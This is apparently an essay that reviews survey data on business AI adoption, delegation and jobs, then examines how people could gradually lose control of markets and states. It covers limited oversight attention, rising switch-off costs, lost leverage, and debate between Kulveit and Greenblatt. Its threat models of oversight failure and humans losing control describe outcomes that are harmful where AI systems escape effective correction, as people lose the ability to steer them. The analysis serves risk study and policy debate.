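Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% had (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The Bureau then broadened the question from the production of goods and services to "any business function", and the figure jumped to about 18%. On the broader question, use rose from 17.3% of firms in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). At that pace, half of all firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

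Large firms are well ahead in using AI. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it. He also noticed that an executive order had made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the survey question. The change doesn't seem to have confused firms, since 25.0% answered yes in the survey ending on 1 November.

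Other surveys give much higher figures because they count different things.

| Who or what the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | October 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 |
| Firms that paid for an AI product that month | 56% | September 2026 |
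| Firms whose executives report using AI, weighted by employees | 78% | Late 2025 |

The 32% comes from a Census Bureau paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The worker figure and the 78% come from a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Brown (2026) explains in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* that when firms are weighted by headcount, one executive's yes counts for every worker at a big company. If a bank with 910 employees uses AI and nine shops with ten employees each don't, 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers are at a firm that does.

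The 56% figure is from Ramp, a company that processes corporate spending. It covers only businesses in Ramp's own data, which may not be typical (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). It also misses free tools and AI built into other software (St. Louis Fed, *Which businesses are using AI technology?*, 2026).

Hours of use are more informative than any of these percentages. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69% used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, and an hour spent using AI isn't necessarily an hour of work that AI has taken over.

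### How often do people hand over a whole task?

*Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (Bloomberg Government, September 2025) reported that 77% of companies' use of Claude followed "automation patterns", Anthropic's label for Claude completing a task with little or no input from the user. This figure is a poor estimate of how much work nobody checks. The label includes exchanges in which someone asks for one change after another, such as making an email more casual, so a person who reads every draft can count as automating. A company's software can also send Claude's answer to an employee for approval, which Anthropic's records wouldn't show.

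Anthropic (2026) found that by February 2026, automation had fallen sharply in the data from companies' own software, and collaboration had increased slightly in ordinary chats. People who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newcomers to give it an instruction and let it work on its own, and more of their conversations succeeded. This is evidence against the idea that people delegate more simply because they get used to AI. It doesn't prove that experience makes them delegate less, because early adopters differ from later ones in many ways.

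Coding agents are changing this. In the June 2026 data, Anthropic rated how many decisions users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, scored 0.37 points higher than chats. Most of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of work. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that did so took one human instruction. A gap remained when both products used the same model, so how much people delegate depends partly on how a company designs its product. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agents has also more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic's study of coding sessions.

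Anthropic is probably near the upper limit of how much work organizations delegate to AI today. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that most of the 132 engineers and researchers the company surveyed in August 2025 thought they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. A year later, AI agents were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Running time overstates output, and the agents' work still has to go through people. Four-fifths of the delays in Claude sessions came from an agent waiting for a human, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

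Those people can't be reading everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading it all would take even non-technical staff half the working week, but employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

### Jobs and hiring

If firms had handed over a large share of their work to AI, some should need fewer people. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. According to Tabarrok, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Only about 18% of firms were using AI then, so up to a quarter of those users may have seen some effect, split almost evenly between increases and decreases in employment.

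Anthropic's economists got a different impression from interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. They heard about reduced hiring but few layoffs, according to *Working with AI* (2026). *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated. One company had cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules.

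These findings conflict less than they seem to. A company that grows without adding staff can truthfully tell the Census Bureau that its employment hasn't changed. Anthropic's customers are also keener on AI than the average firm, and the interviews took place after another year of AI progress.

Reduced hiring would affect young people first. In 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from payroll records that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it could do many of the tasks, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed occupations. In its own study of the labour market, published in March 2026, Anthropic found that young people's rate of entry into exposed jobs had fallen by 14%, with no similar effect on people over 25. Anthropic described that result as "barely statistically significant",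 according to the website State of AI.

AI may not be the only cause. Interest rates rose and technology companies stopped expanding around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford study partly deals with this by comparing workers within the same firm, but a firm that is short of money may stop hiring juniors whether or not AI could do their work.

At Anthropic, entry-level recruits fell from nearly 30% of technical hires to 9% after March 2025, and the company attributes the change to AI. Bot Mutiny notes that researchers quoted by the *Guardian* questioned Anthropic's motives for the report, since the company was expected to go public soon. A company that sells AI gains from appearing to need fewer people, but a firm would also hire fewer juniors if agents did the work it used to give them.

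### Productivity and pay across the economy

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about the average annual increase since the Second World War. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in producing the country's output. The *International Business Times* reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year with that share below half since records began in 1929.

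Neither figure isolates the effect of AI. Output per hour also rises when firms buy better machinery, when low-productivity businesses close, or when demand picks up and existing staff get busier. AI can even lower it at first, because the hours employees spend learning a new system or redesigning a process don't yet produce anything for customers.

Still, the productivity figure limits how much work firms can have handed over to AI in the past year. If AI had taken over 5% of all working hours, that alone would have raised output per hour by roughly 5%, whether the people it replaced found equally productive work or stopped working. Either AI took over a much smaller share, or something else was holding productivity down.

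The fall in labour's share could have happened without AI doing anyone's job. If chip makers earn record profits from selling to data centres, capital's share of income rises as soon as they sell the chips, however little work the chips do. Labour's share was also falling in the 2000s, long before chatbots. The measure leaves out most of what self-employed people earn, which is one reason it is so far below the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues give for workers' share of output. A continued fall would fit the theory that full automation moves income to the owners of machines, but a decade of weak unions and high profits could also explain it.

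### Why does use lag behind ability?

AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks in software and technical work, but actual use of Claude covered only 33%, according to the newsletter *The Entry Point Is Closing*. These figures, from Anthropic's March study, appear in many accounts of the gap between what AI could do and what it is used for.

The real gap is smaller, because exposure scores of this kind usually count a task if a language model could help a person do it in half the time, which is much easier for the model than doing the task alone. Cohere's *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* criticises politicians for relying on such scores, which researchers calculated for one model and an American list of tasks. The 33%, meanwhile, leaves out work that people do with other companies' models.

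Regulation can explain little of the software work that people still do, because hardly any law stops a firm from letting AI write code. It matters far more in medicine, transport and power grids. City AM reports that Anthropic said in its March study that the gap could last for years because of legal limits, technical integration and the need for human oversight.

Unreliability explains more about which work people hand over to AI. Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people give it, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, told Axios for *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). People use Claude most for programming, where errors are easier to catch.

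Reorganisation is the other large obstacle. Kate Jensen, an Anthropic executive, said the hype about business agents in 2025 had been "mostly premature", because many trials never reached everyday use. According to VentureBeat, she blamed the approach, not a lack of effort. She was introducing a product meant to fix the problem, but the interviews in *Working with AI* support her. In those interviews, the most valuable uses often required companies to rearrange people's roles.

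Some of the gap comes from a delay in the data. Firms that told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that AI hadn't changed their employment were describing the second half of 2025, before most of this year's models existed. But the delay is only months, and the biweekly figures on AI use, which are nearly current, show steady growth with no sudden jump.

If unreliability is the main obstacle, adoption could speed up suddenly, because better models would reduce the problem as soon as companies released them. If the main obstacle is the need to reorganise, even much better AI would spread slowly through existing firms, because rearranging a hospital or an insurer takes years.

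### What researchers and economists have forecast

In 2023, AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But they put the 50% date for full automation of every occupation at 2116.

The 69-year gap between the two forecasts makes little sense if an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task more cheaply than people can also do every job, and both questions asked what would be possible, not what firms would adopt. Most respondents answered only one of the questions, so the gap is mainly a difference between groups who saw different wording. The group asked about occupations had first considered when machines could replace particular workers, such as surgeons and lorry drivers.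 Thinking about specific jobs probably made them consider obstacles that didn't occur to the group asked about "every task".

The answers were also unstable over time. A survey one year earlier had given 2060 and 2164, so a year of progress, including the release of ChatGPT, made the dates 13 and 48 years earlier. The survey is good evidence that researchers took full automation seriously in 2023, but its dates are a poor guide to when it will happen.

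Later forecasts mostly cover shorter periods and smaller changes. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Assistance would grow rapidly, but AI would still be far from doing most of the work.

Executives expect even less. Yotzov and colleagues found that they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Nine in ten had seen no effect on either in the previous three years, and they may be assuming that will continue. Frequent users of AI expect faster change. Of about 9,700 Claude users Anthropic surveyed in spring 2026, over a third thought AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. These people had chosen to use Claude and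 about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so they aren't typical workers. They were also predicting what AI would be able to do, rather than its effect on productivity or employment.

Economists' models disagree by even more, and much of the disagreement comes from a few inputs. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI over ten years like this:

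1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks.
2. Automating them would be profitable in 23% of cases, which leaves 4.6% of tasks.
3. AI would cut the total cost of those tasks by about 14%.
4. The economy would therefore get about 0.66% more output from the same labour and capital.

The 23% is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision and is now out of date, but even their most generous figure, 49%, would raise the result to only 1.4%. The effect would be much larger only if AI could do far more than 20% of tasks, which current agents probably can.

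At the other extreme, in Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the funder Open Philanthropy, AI took a median of about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model falls in between, with growth approaching 10% a year by 2040 at the fastest.

### What AI companies have forecast

Companies forecast much earlier dates. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching that target would automate one occupation, though an unusually important one.

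Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (*The Companies That Win With AI Won’t Just Cut Costs*, 2026). In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, said AI would fully automate most tasks done by lawyers, accountants and other white-collar workers within 12 to 18 months.

*AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that by June both Suleyman and Altman had backed away from their predictions of job losses. Suleyman said he had meant that AI would help people complete tasks, not replace their roles. Altman, who had expected more entry-level office jobs to disappear by then, said his "intuitions were just off". Mousicos says Amodei changed his mind too, but gives no statement from him.

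Altman's admission carries more weight than Suleyman's revision, because Altman compared a forecast with what had happened, while Suleyman changed his claim before its deadline, which falls between February and August 2027. Both had commercial reasons to soften their forecasts, since customers and voters dislike mass unemployment. They also had reasons to make dramatic forecasts when raising money. Neither withdrew the prediction that AI will be able to do the work.

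### The case for a fast transition

The strongest argument that the handover could happen quickly is that AI could do the research that improves AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher, argues that the supply of outstanding AI researchers could go from 10,000 to 10 million or more once machines can do their work. Better AI would then produce still better AI, without waiting for more people to be trained.

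Experiments limit this feedback because they need computing time, no matter how many researchers there are. Suppose AI does four-fifths of research work 100 times faster, but the remaining fifth, waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. Research would then go just under five times as fast, which would still fit ten years of progress into a little over two.

Shulman also expects robots to build robots. If a million robots, and the mines and factories that supply them, doubled every year, there would be about a billion robots after ten years. If doubling took three years, the same growth would take 30 years. He considers doubling within months a conservative guess, since some living things copy themselves in days. But robots, unlike living things, need chips, and chip factories take years to build and depend on thousands of specialised suppliers.

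Wiblin asked Shulman in their interview why growth hasn't already accelerated if such a change is coming. Shulman answered that computers have so far added very little to the world's total brainpower. Ten million of the best AI chips, at roughly one human brain each, would be a small addition to eight billion people. On this view, we should expect growth to stay slow until shortly before the change.

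### The case for a slow one

Past technologies took decades to spread. Electricity took over 30 years to reach American farm households, as Anthropic notes in its study of how AI is spreading. Factory owners didn't get most of the benefit until about 40 years after the first power stations. At first they replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. Productivity rose only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

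AI has reached users much faster. The same study found that 40% of US employees used it at work in 2025, double the share in 2023. But signing up for a chatbot is easier than wiring a farm, and workplaces may be adopting AI without reorganizing around it, like a factory that bought the big motor but kept its old layout. The spread is also uneven. Anthropic's February data suggested that American states would take five to nine years to reach similar use per person, up from an earlier estimate of two to five, and that the gap between countries was widening.

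Firms that start out with AI wouldn't have to reorganise. If they could undercut older companies, the transition would take only as long as those companies took to fail. This is still a prediction, because most trials in which AI ran a whole business have lost money so far.

Physical work is the strongest reason to doubt that AI will do most economic tasks very soon. Anthropic's robot study implies that physical tasks fill roughly 45% of working hours. Without robots, AI would have to take over about nine-tenths of the remaining hours to reach half of the total. That could happen if AI researchers succeed in automating their own work, but for it to happen before the early 2030s, firms would have to adopt AI far faster than they have so far. If robots improve only at their recent pace, AI might do most office work for many years before machines do most work of all kinds.

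### Signs that would tell them apart

| Measure | Latest figure | Sign of a fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the computer industry's revenue when computing power doubles | About a fifth of a doubling | A full doubling or more |
| OpenAI research tasks of two to four hours that agents finish without help | 46% | Nearly all, with agents also choosing what to study |
| Fall in robot prices | About 3% a year | 10% or more a year |
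| Growth in US output per hour | 2.1% a year | Above 5% for several years |

The revenue test is Shulman's, and the other thresholds are rough. His test works because computing power that can replace only a few kinds of work soon runs out of valuable uses, whereas an economy can keep expanding if it adds workers of every kind. If computing power doubled ten times, revenue would grow only fourfold at the historical rate, but about a thousandfold if it doubled each time too.

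Revenue can be a misleading measure during an investment boom, when AI companies borrow to buy chips in the hope of future customers. A better measure would count only what firms outside the AI industry pay for finished work. The research figures would probably change first and output per hour last, because output per hour averages over hospitals, building sites and restaurants as well as software companies. A government that waited for output per hour to change before making rules about delegation could find that AI companies had handed over most of their own decisions years earlier.

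## How could control weaken even if AI does as it is told?

People could lose control of markets and states even if every AI system faithfully follows the instructions of whoever runs it, whether that is a person, a company or a government. They might have too little attention to notice where markets and states are heading, or depend on AI so heavily that stopping it would do too much harm. And once firms and governments no longer need people's work, they may have less reason to care what people want.

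### Half a minute per worker

Christiano imagines 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, or 1,000 for every person on Earth, including children. A person who spent eight hours a day supervising them could give each worker about 29 seconds. He then imagines 70 trillion workers, which would reduce that to about three seconds each. Because AI systems can work around the clock, even in the first case a manager would see at most 1/3,000 of what each one did.

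No company is close to this. Even at Anthropic, where agents run for about six hours for every hour an employee works, that ratio would have to rise roughly 170-fold.

The sum exaggerates the problem in one respect, because managers have never needed to watch every worker. If Google's chief executive divided an eight-hour day equally among 200,000 employees, each would get a seventh of a second. He instead directs the company through layers of managers, who each deal with a few people and pass on what matters. AI systems could fill the middle layers, and if they follow instructions, they might pass orders down more faithfully than human managers do.

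Getting the right information back to the people in charge is harder than giving the AI systems instructions. A bank might have 1,000 AI loan officers that each decide 20 applications a day and have been told to lend wherever the risk of default is low. If one person supervises them and spends five minutes on each file, she can read 96 of the day's 20,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift.

Reading a random sample is a good way to find common faults but not rare ones. If 1% of decisions break the bank's rules, she has a 62% chance of finding one on any given day and a 99% chance within a working week. If one decision a day is disastrously wrong, she has about a 1 in 200 chance of reading it. She could also read sampled files for months without noticing that the bank had almost stopped lending in one small town, because each refusal there would look reasonable by itself.

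She would see this at once in a summary of loans by town, but someone has to think to ask for one. An AI system that writes exactly the report she requested may leave out a problem that nobody mentioned. She could ask for "anything the board might object to", which would help to the extent that the AI could predict the board's objections.

AI reviewers could check all 20,000 files against the rules, although reviewers built on the same model as the loan officers may miss the same things. But in this example, no loan officer broke a rule. Whether the town should have access to credit is a question about the bank's purpose. Reviewers can refer such questions to people, but people still have to answer them, and a supervisor who receives a thousand a day will end up approving whatever the AI recommends.

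So people's limited attention restricts how often they can reconsider their goals more than how well they can enforce the goals they have written down. Christiano accepts that people might keep making every decision about a company's goals with the help of increasingly elaborate assistants. He thinks this becomes implausible as the economy grows and machines plan better, because the AI systems that people leave alone would outnumber and outperform the ones they manage closely. If he is right, the firms that most often ask people what they want would make up a shrinking share of the economy.

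### The rising cost of switching off

People who noticed a problem might still be unable to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how dependence could build up:

1. Firms use AI to write emails and handle administration.
2. This saves money, so they let it run projects, then departments, then supply chains too large for any person to manage.
3. Business speeds up, and firms need still more AI just to keep pace.
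4. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back.
5. Stopping the AI would now cut off people's livelihoods, so nobody does it.

Each step in this sequence is a small, sensible decision that saves time or money, and nobody means to give up authority. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the same to happen in armed forces, because a country that removed AI from its defences would be weaker than its rivals.

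The disruption from switching off an AI system can also grow faster than the amount of work people delegate to it. Suppose a city government has ten departments of ten people each. One AI system runs every department the city automates, and the city lets those staff go. If the system stops, each remaining department can spare one person to fill in. After the city automates one department, nine people are available to do the work of ten, but after it automates five, only five are available to do the work of fifty.

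| Departments run by AI | People available to help | Helpers per failed department |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first city department to automate takes little risk, because nine colleagues in other departments can step in. But each department that automates after it removes a helper the others were counting on, and no department's budget includes that loss. Nine managers could each make a reasonable choice and together leave the city with one person to cover nine departments.

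Hendrycks and colleagues compare this dependence to power grids, which nobody can shut off without doing immense harm. But people in rich countries have depended on electricity for about a century without losing control of their societies to it. People decide what the power is used for, and they can replace a power station, dismiss a utility's managers or change the rules on prices without interrupting the supply. Being able to shut off the whole system matters less when people can fix it one part at a time.

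Banking is a closer comparison, since banks decide who gets money. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. Credit markets seized up, and within three weeks Congress had authorised $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The government had to keep the banking system running, even though the banks hadn't tried to take power from it. Regulators can, however, close a single bank while the others keep operating. They took over Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and its customers could withdraw all their money the following Monday, but only because the government had guaranteed every deposit.

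How easily users can switch suppliers would mainly determine whether dependence on AI is like 2008 or 2023. A firm that can move its work to a competing model within a day depends on AI, but not on any particular AI company. If most of the economy ran on one company's model, that company could win concessions from a government much as the banks did. As long as AI systems do what they are told, people can change course by giving new instructions, without switching anything off, so depending on AI mostly means depending on whoever has the right to instruct it.

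Countries have also escaped deep dependence. In 2021 Germany bought more than half its imported gas from Russia. By September 2022 Russia had stopped direct deliveries. Germany used less gas, found other suppliers and opened its first terminal for liquefied gas that December, while the government set aside up to €200 billion to protect households and firms from high prices. The switch was expensive, but it was possible because other countries had gas to sell and German engineers knew how to bring it in. If people no longer knew how to do the work they had handed to AI, they would have to rely on AI to plan how to stop depending on it.

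### Why it matters that people are needed

The third mechanism would operate even if people had plenty of attention and could switch AI off without much loss. Kulveit and colleagues say that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and boycotting. They think it may matter more that none of these systems can run without people. They add that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

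- **Firms** need workers to produce goods and customers to buy them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy.
- **Governments** need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate people and keep them productive. They also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders.
- **Cultures** need people to carry their ideas. A movement that ruins its followers tends to die out with them.

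AI could weaken each of these ties. A firm could use AI workers and sell mainly to other automated firms. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and enforce its laws with machines. Harmful ideas could spread from one AI system to another without healthy human followers.

Even obedient AI could weaken people's control over their government, because it would carry out orders that human security forces might refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Members of an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the coup's opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

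Being needed does not by itself give people influence. Plantation owners and feudal lords relied on the labour of enslaved people and serfs for centuries while giving them little or no say. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the social scientist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they had to obtain money and military service from their populations. But people also had to be able to organise and withhold something in order to bargain. If influence has several causes, it may weaken but not disappear when people are no longer needed. Courts and elections might continue, at least for a while, because people are used to them and believe in them.

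### Losing importance or losing a living

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer but lose their share of influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a society that looks wealthy. The invented figures below show how close the two can be.

| | Before AI | Relative loss | Absolute loss |
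|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the economy | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary people's income | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Their share of the economy | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Price of food, housing and energy | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Basics their income can buy | 100 | 300 | 50 |

People's income is the same in the last two columns, but in the last one automated firms have outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so three times the income buys half as much.

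Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. Similarly, a human economy could flourish but remain marginal within a much larger machine economy.

Kulveit and colleagues consider a relative loss enormous even if people's incomes tripled, because humanity could no longer direct most of its resources towards its own ends. Some people might gladly accept that loss, but the comfortable outcome might not last, because people with 3% of all spending would have little power to stop land prices from rising sixfold.

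The table does not show who receives the other 97%. If AI systems own nothing and follow instructions, the money must belong to someone else, which could be a small group of owners, or companies and states that keep reinvesting it. Kulveit and colleagues also allow that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, but that is hard to reconcile with systems that only do what people tell them.

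### Do oil states support the argument?

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, so Kulveit and colleagues' main example is rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from natural resources such as oil. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to take part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The evidence on whether resource wealth makes countries less democratic is mixed. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-producing states were 50% more likely than countries without oil to have autocratic rulers. The gap opened only around 1980, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries. This fits the argument well, since the harm seems to come from money that reaches rulers directly. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their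 own pasts, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them less democratic.

Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, and it still is. That is encouraging for countries that already have strong institutions. But most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so the state has continued to depend on them.

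The Gulf monarchies look more like cases of relative disempowerment. Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax and receive generous public services. They kept these benefits but lost much of their political influence in May 2024, when the emir dissolved their elected parliament, the most powerful in the Gulf, and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

The example of oil states could understate or overstate the risk from AI. These states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, so a fully automated state could ignore its citizens more completely. But a single government tends to control a country's oil, whereas AI could have many owners who limit one another's power. The example shows that governments can become less responsive when they need people less, but not that they usually do.

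### Pensioners and shareholders

Pensioners seem to be a counterexample to the idea that people need to be useful to the economy to have political influence. They no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies court them. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by inflation, wage growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest.

But pensioners live among workers who love them, vote with them and expect to retire too. Nobody knows whether a population made up almost entirely of pensioners could protect itself as well. There is a small hint in Alaska, which pays residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, whether or not they work. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state government. But in 2016, after oil revenue fell, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Alaskans could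 defend an income they hadn't worked for, up to a point, because politicians needed their votes.

Shareholders are a stronger counterexample. A company that sold its shares decades ago may need nothing from the people who hold them now, but they can still elect its directors and collect its dividends because courts uphold their rights. Ownership could also preserve people's influence after full automation, but the richest tenth of American households own about nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Ownership would give most people little influence unless governments spread it far more widely.

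Both groups show that people can rely on a legal right instead of on being useful, but also that the right depends on the state to enforce it. The most important question for people without work is therefore whether they would keep control of the state.

### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can weaken each other as well as strengthen each other. People who lose economic power can use their votes to tax the owners of AI, but companies can also use their profits to influence politics. Tobacco companies did this for decades, influencing both governments and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same with far more money, and each favourable law would bring it more.

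Doctors, courts and voters did eventually beat the tobacco industry, despite its wealth and long head start. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% did by 2022. But this took decades, and the industry's power was confined to one product. Companies whose AI systems also wrote the news, advised ministers and drafted laws would be much harder to oppose.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that solving the problem in one area can move it to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People are no longer poor, but the government now depends on the companies for revenue, and people depend on the government for everything they buy. A government that once had to persuade people to pay taxes could instead threaten to stop paying them. Similarly, a state given powers to protect people from manipulative AI content could use those powers to control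 what people read.

People without wages would be even weaker without redistribution, but its form matters. A dividend that a minister can cancel gives people less security than shares they own outright, and shares give less security if a single court can void them.

### If AI obeys, why not ask it for help?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, challenged the argument soon after it appeared in January 2025. He doubted that this kind of failure was plausible if developers could cheaply make each AI system follow its designers' intentions. He was more worried that a few people would use such systems to seize power. His objection is appealing because obedient AI could warn people that they were losing influence, explain which law was responsible and help them organise against it.

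Jan Kulveit replied that organisations rather than individuals develop and deploy most AI. He argued that these organisations serve people less reliably than they seem to, so AI systems that faithfully serve organisations could still leave people powerless.

Each side is right about a different part of the problem. Good advisers would greatly reduce the shortage of attention. The bank's supervisor could have one that studied every town and told her what she would want to know. Advisers would help less with competition, because a firm that fully understands the danger may still lose business if it alone holds back. They could help firms and governments negotiate an agreement, but the parties would still have to want one. A person with no job might also afford only a modest adviser, while a company could use a million copies of a better one to argue the opposing case.

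The dispute is partly about terminology. If AI always obeys, then when most people lose control, some other people or organisations have usually gained it. Greenblatt would call the clearest cases a power grab. Kulveit and colleagues also want to include cases where nobody intended the result and no individual could easily reverse it, such as a market in which every firm follows its incentives and its AI systems do what it tells them.

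Jedlička objects that such scenarios include nothing to slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues address this by predicting that companies will use their growing wealth to weaken political and cultural resistance as people come to need it. So far, the evidence for this political prediction is thin. Large majorities of Americans want their government to keep AI under human control. Public awareness of gradual disempowerment is also growing. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported researchers' warning that the time to prepare for it is now.

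### When is a loss permanent?

People have lost influence and regained it many times, so anyone who argues that they will lose it for good has to explain why they couldn't regain it again. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and there is no realistic way to restore it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets this standard. Failure to recover by a certain date would also prove little, because recovery might take longer.

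They also separate how much influence people have at a given moment from the chance that they will avoid losing it for good. People under a ten-year emergency government may have little influence now but a good chance of regaining it, if they still know how to govern themselves and the army still answers to the constitution. If a prosperous country keeps its elections but hands its police, courts and factories to a few suppliers, its citizens might have considerable influence today but poor prospects of recovering it if they lost it.

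By this standard, the attention problem looks the easiest to reverse, since people could slow down or simplify what they had delegated. Dependence can be reversed as long as people keep alternatives and the skills to use them. Lost leverage is the most likely of the three to become permanent, because the people who needed to demand change would have little to bargain with. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to fear that this loss would be permanent, but they don't show that it would be.

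### What a panel of experts thought

The 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 participants about 24 risks. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covered people delegating key decisions to AI as well as AI decisions that reduce human control. Of the participants, 127 described themselves as having expertise in this risk. The survey ran for up to three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

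Experts estimated how likely each risk in their field was to cause various levels of harm by 2030, both if organisations carry on as now and if there are practical, cost-effective safeguards. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Even with safeguards, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%, and loss of agency wasn't among them, so the panel's estimate for it lies between 5% and 10%.

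The study covered only the following five years, and the world economy can absorb a $100 billion loss, so the figure isn't an estimate of permanent disempowerment. The figure may also be too high, because some participants had put themselves forward, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

The panel's other answers fit Greenblatt's concern better than Kulveit's. It estimated an 18% chance that the concentration of power among those who own or control AI would cause a catastrophe without new safeguards, and an 11% chance with them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, says that problems caused by factors such as market concentration and the replacement of human labour may be hard to solve with guardrails on AI models alone, and also suggests competition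 policy and labour protections.

In written comments, one expert predicted that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could "just turn it off" to find out what had gone wrong. The expert also expected people to neglect the loss of human agency over the next five years, even though those years might be the only time when action could avoid the worst outcomes.

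## Could people hand over most work and stay in control?

Shareholders and voters control companies and governments that they don't run, and most of them couldn't do the work themselves. If people can stay in charge of a company or a state while others do nearly all its work, they might also be able to stay in charge while AI systems do most of the economy's work. This objection is harder to answer than doubts about AI's abilities, because it could hold even if AI did all the work.

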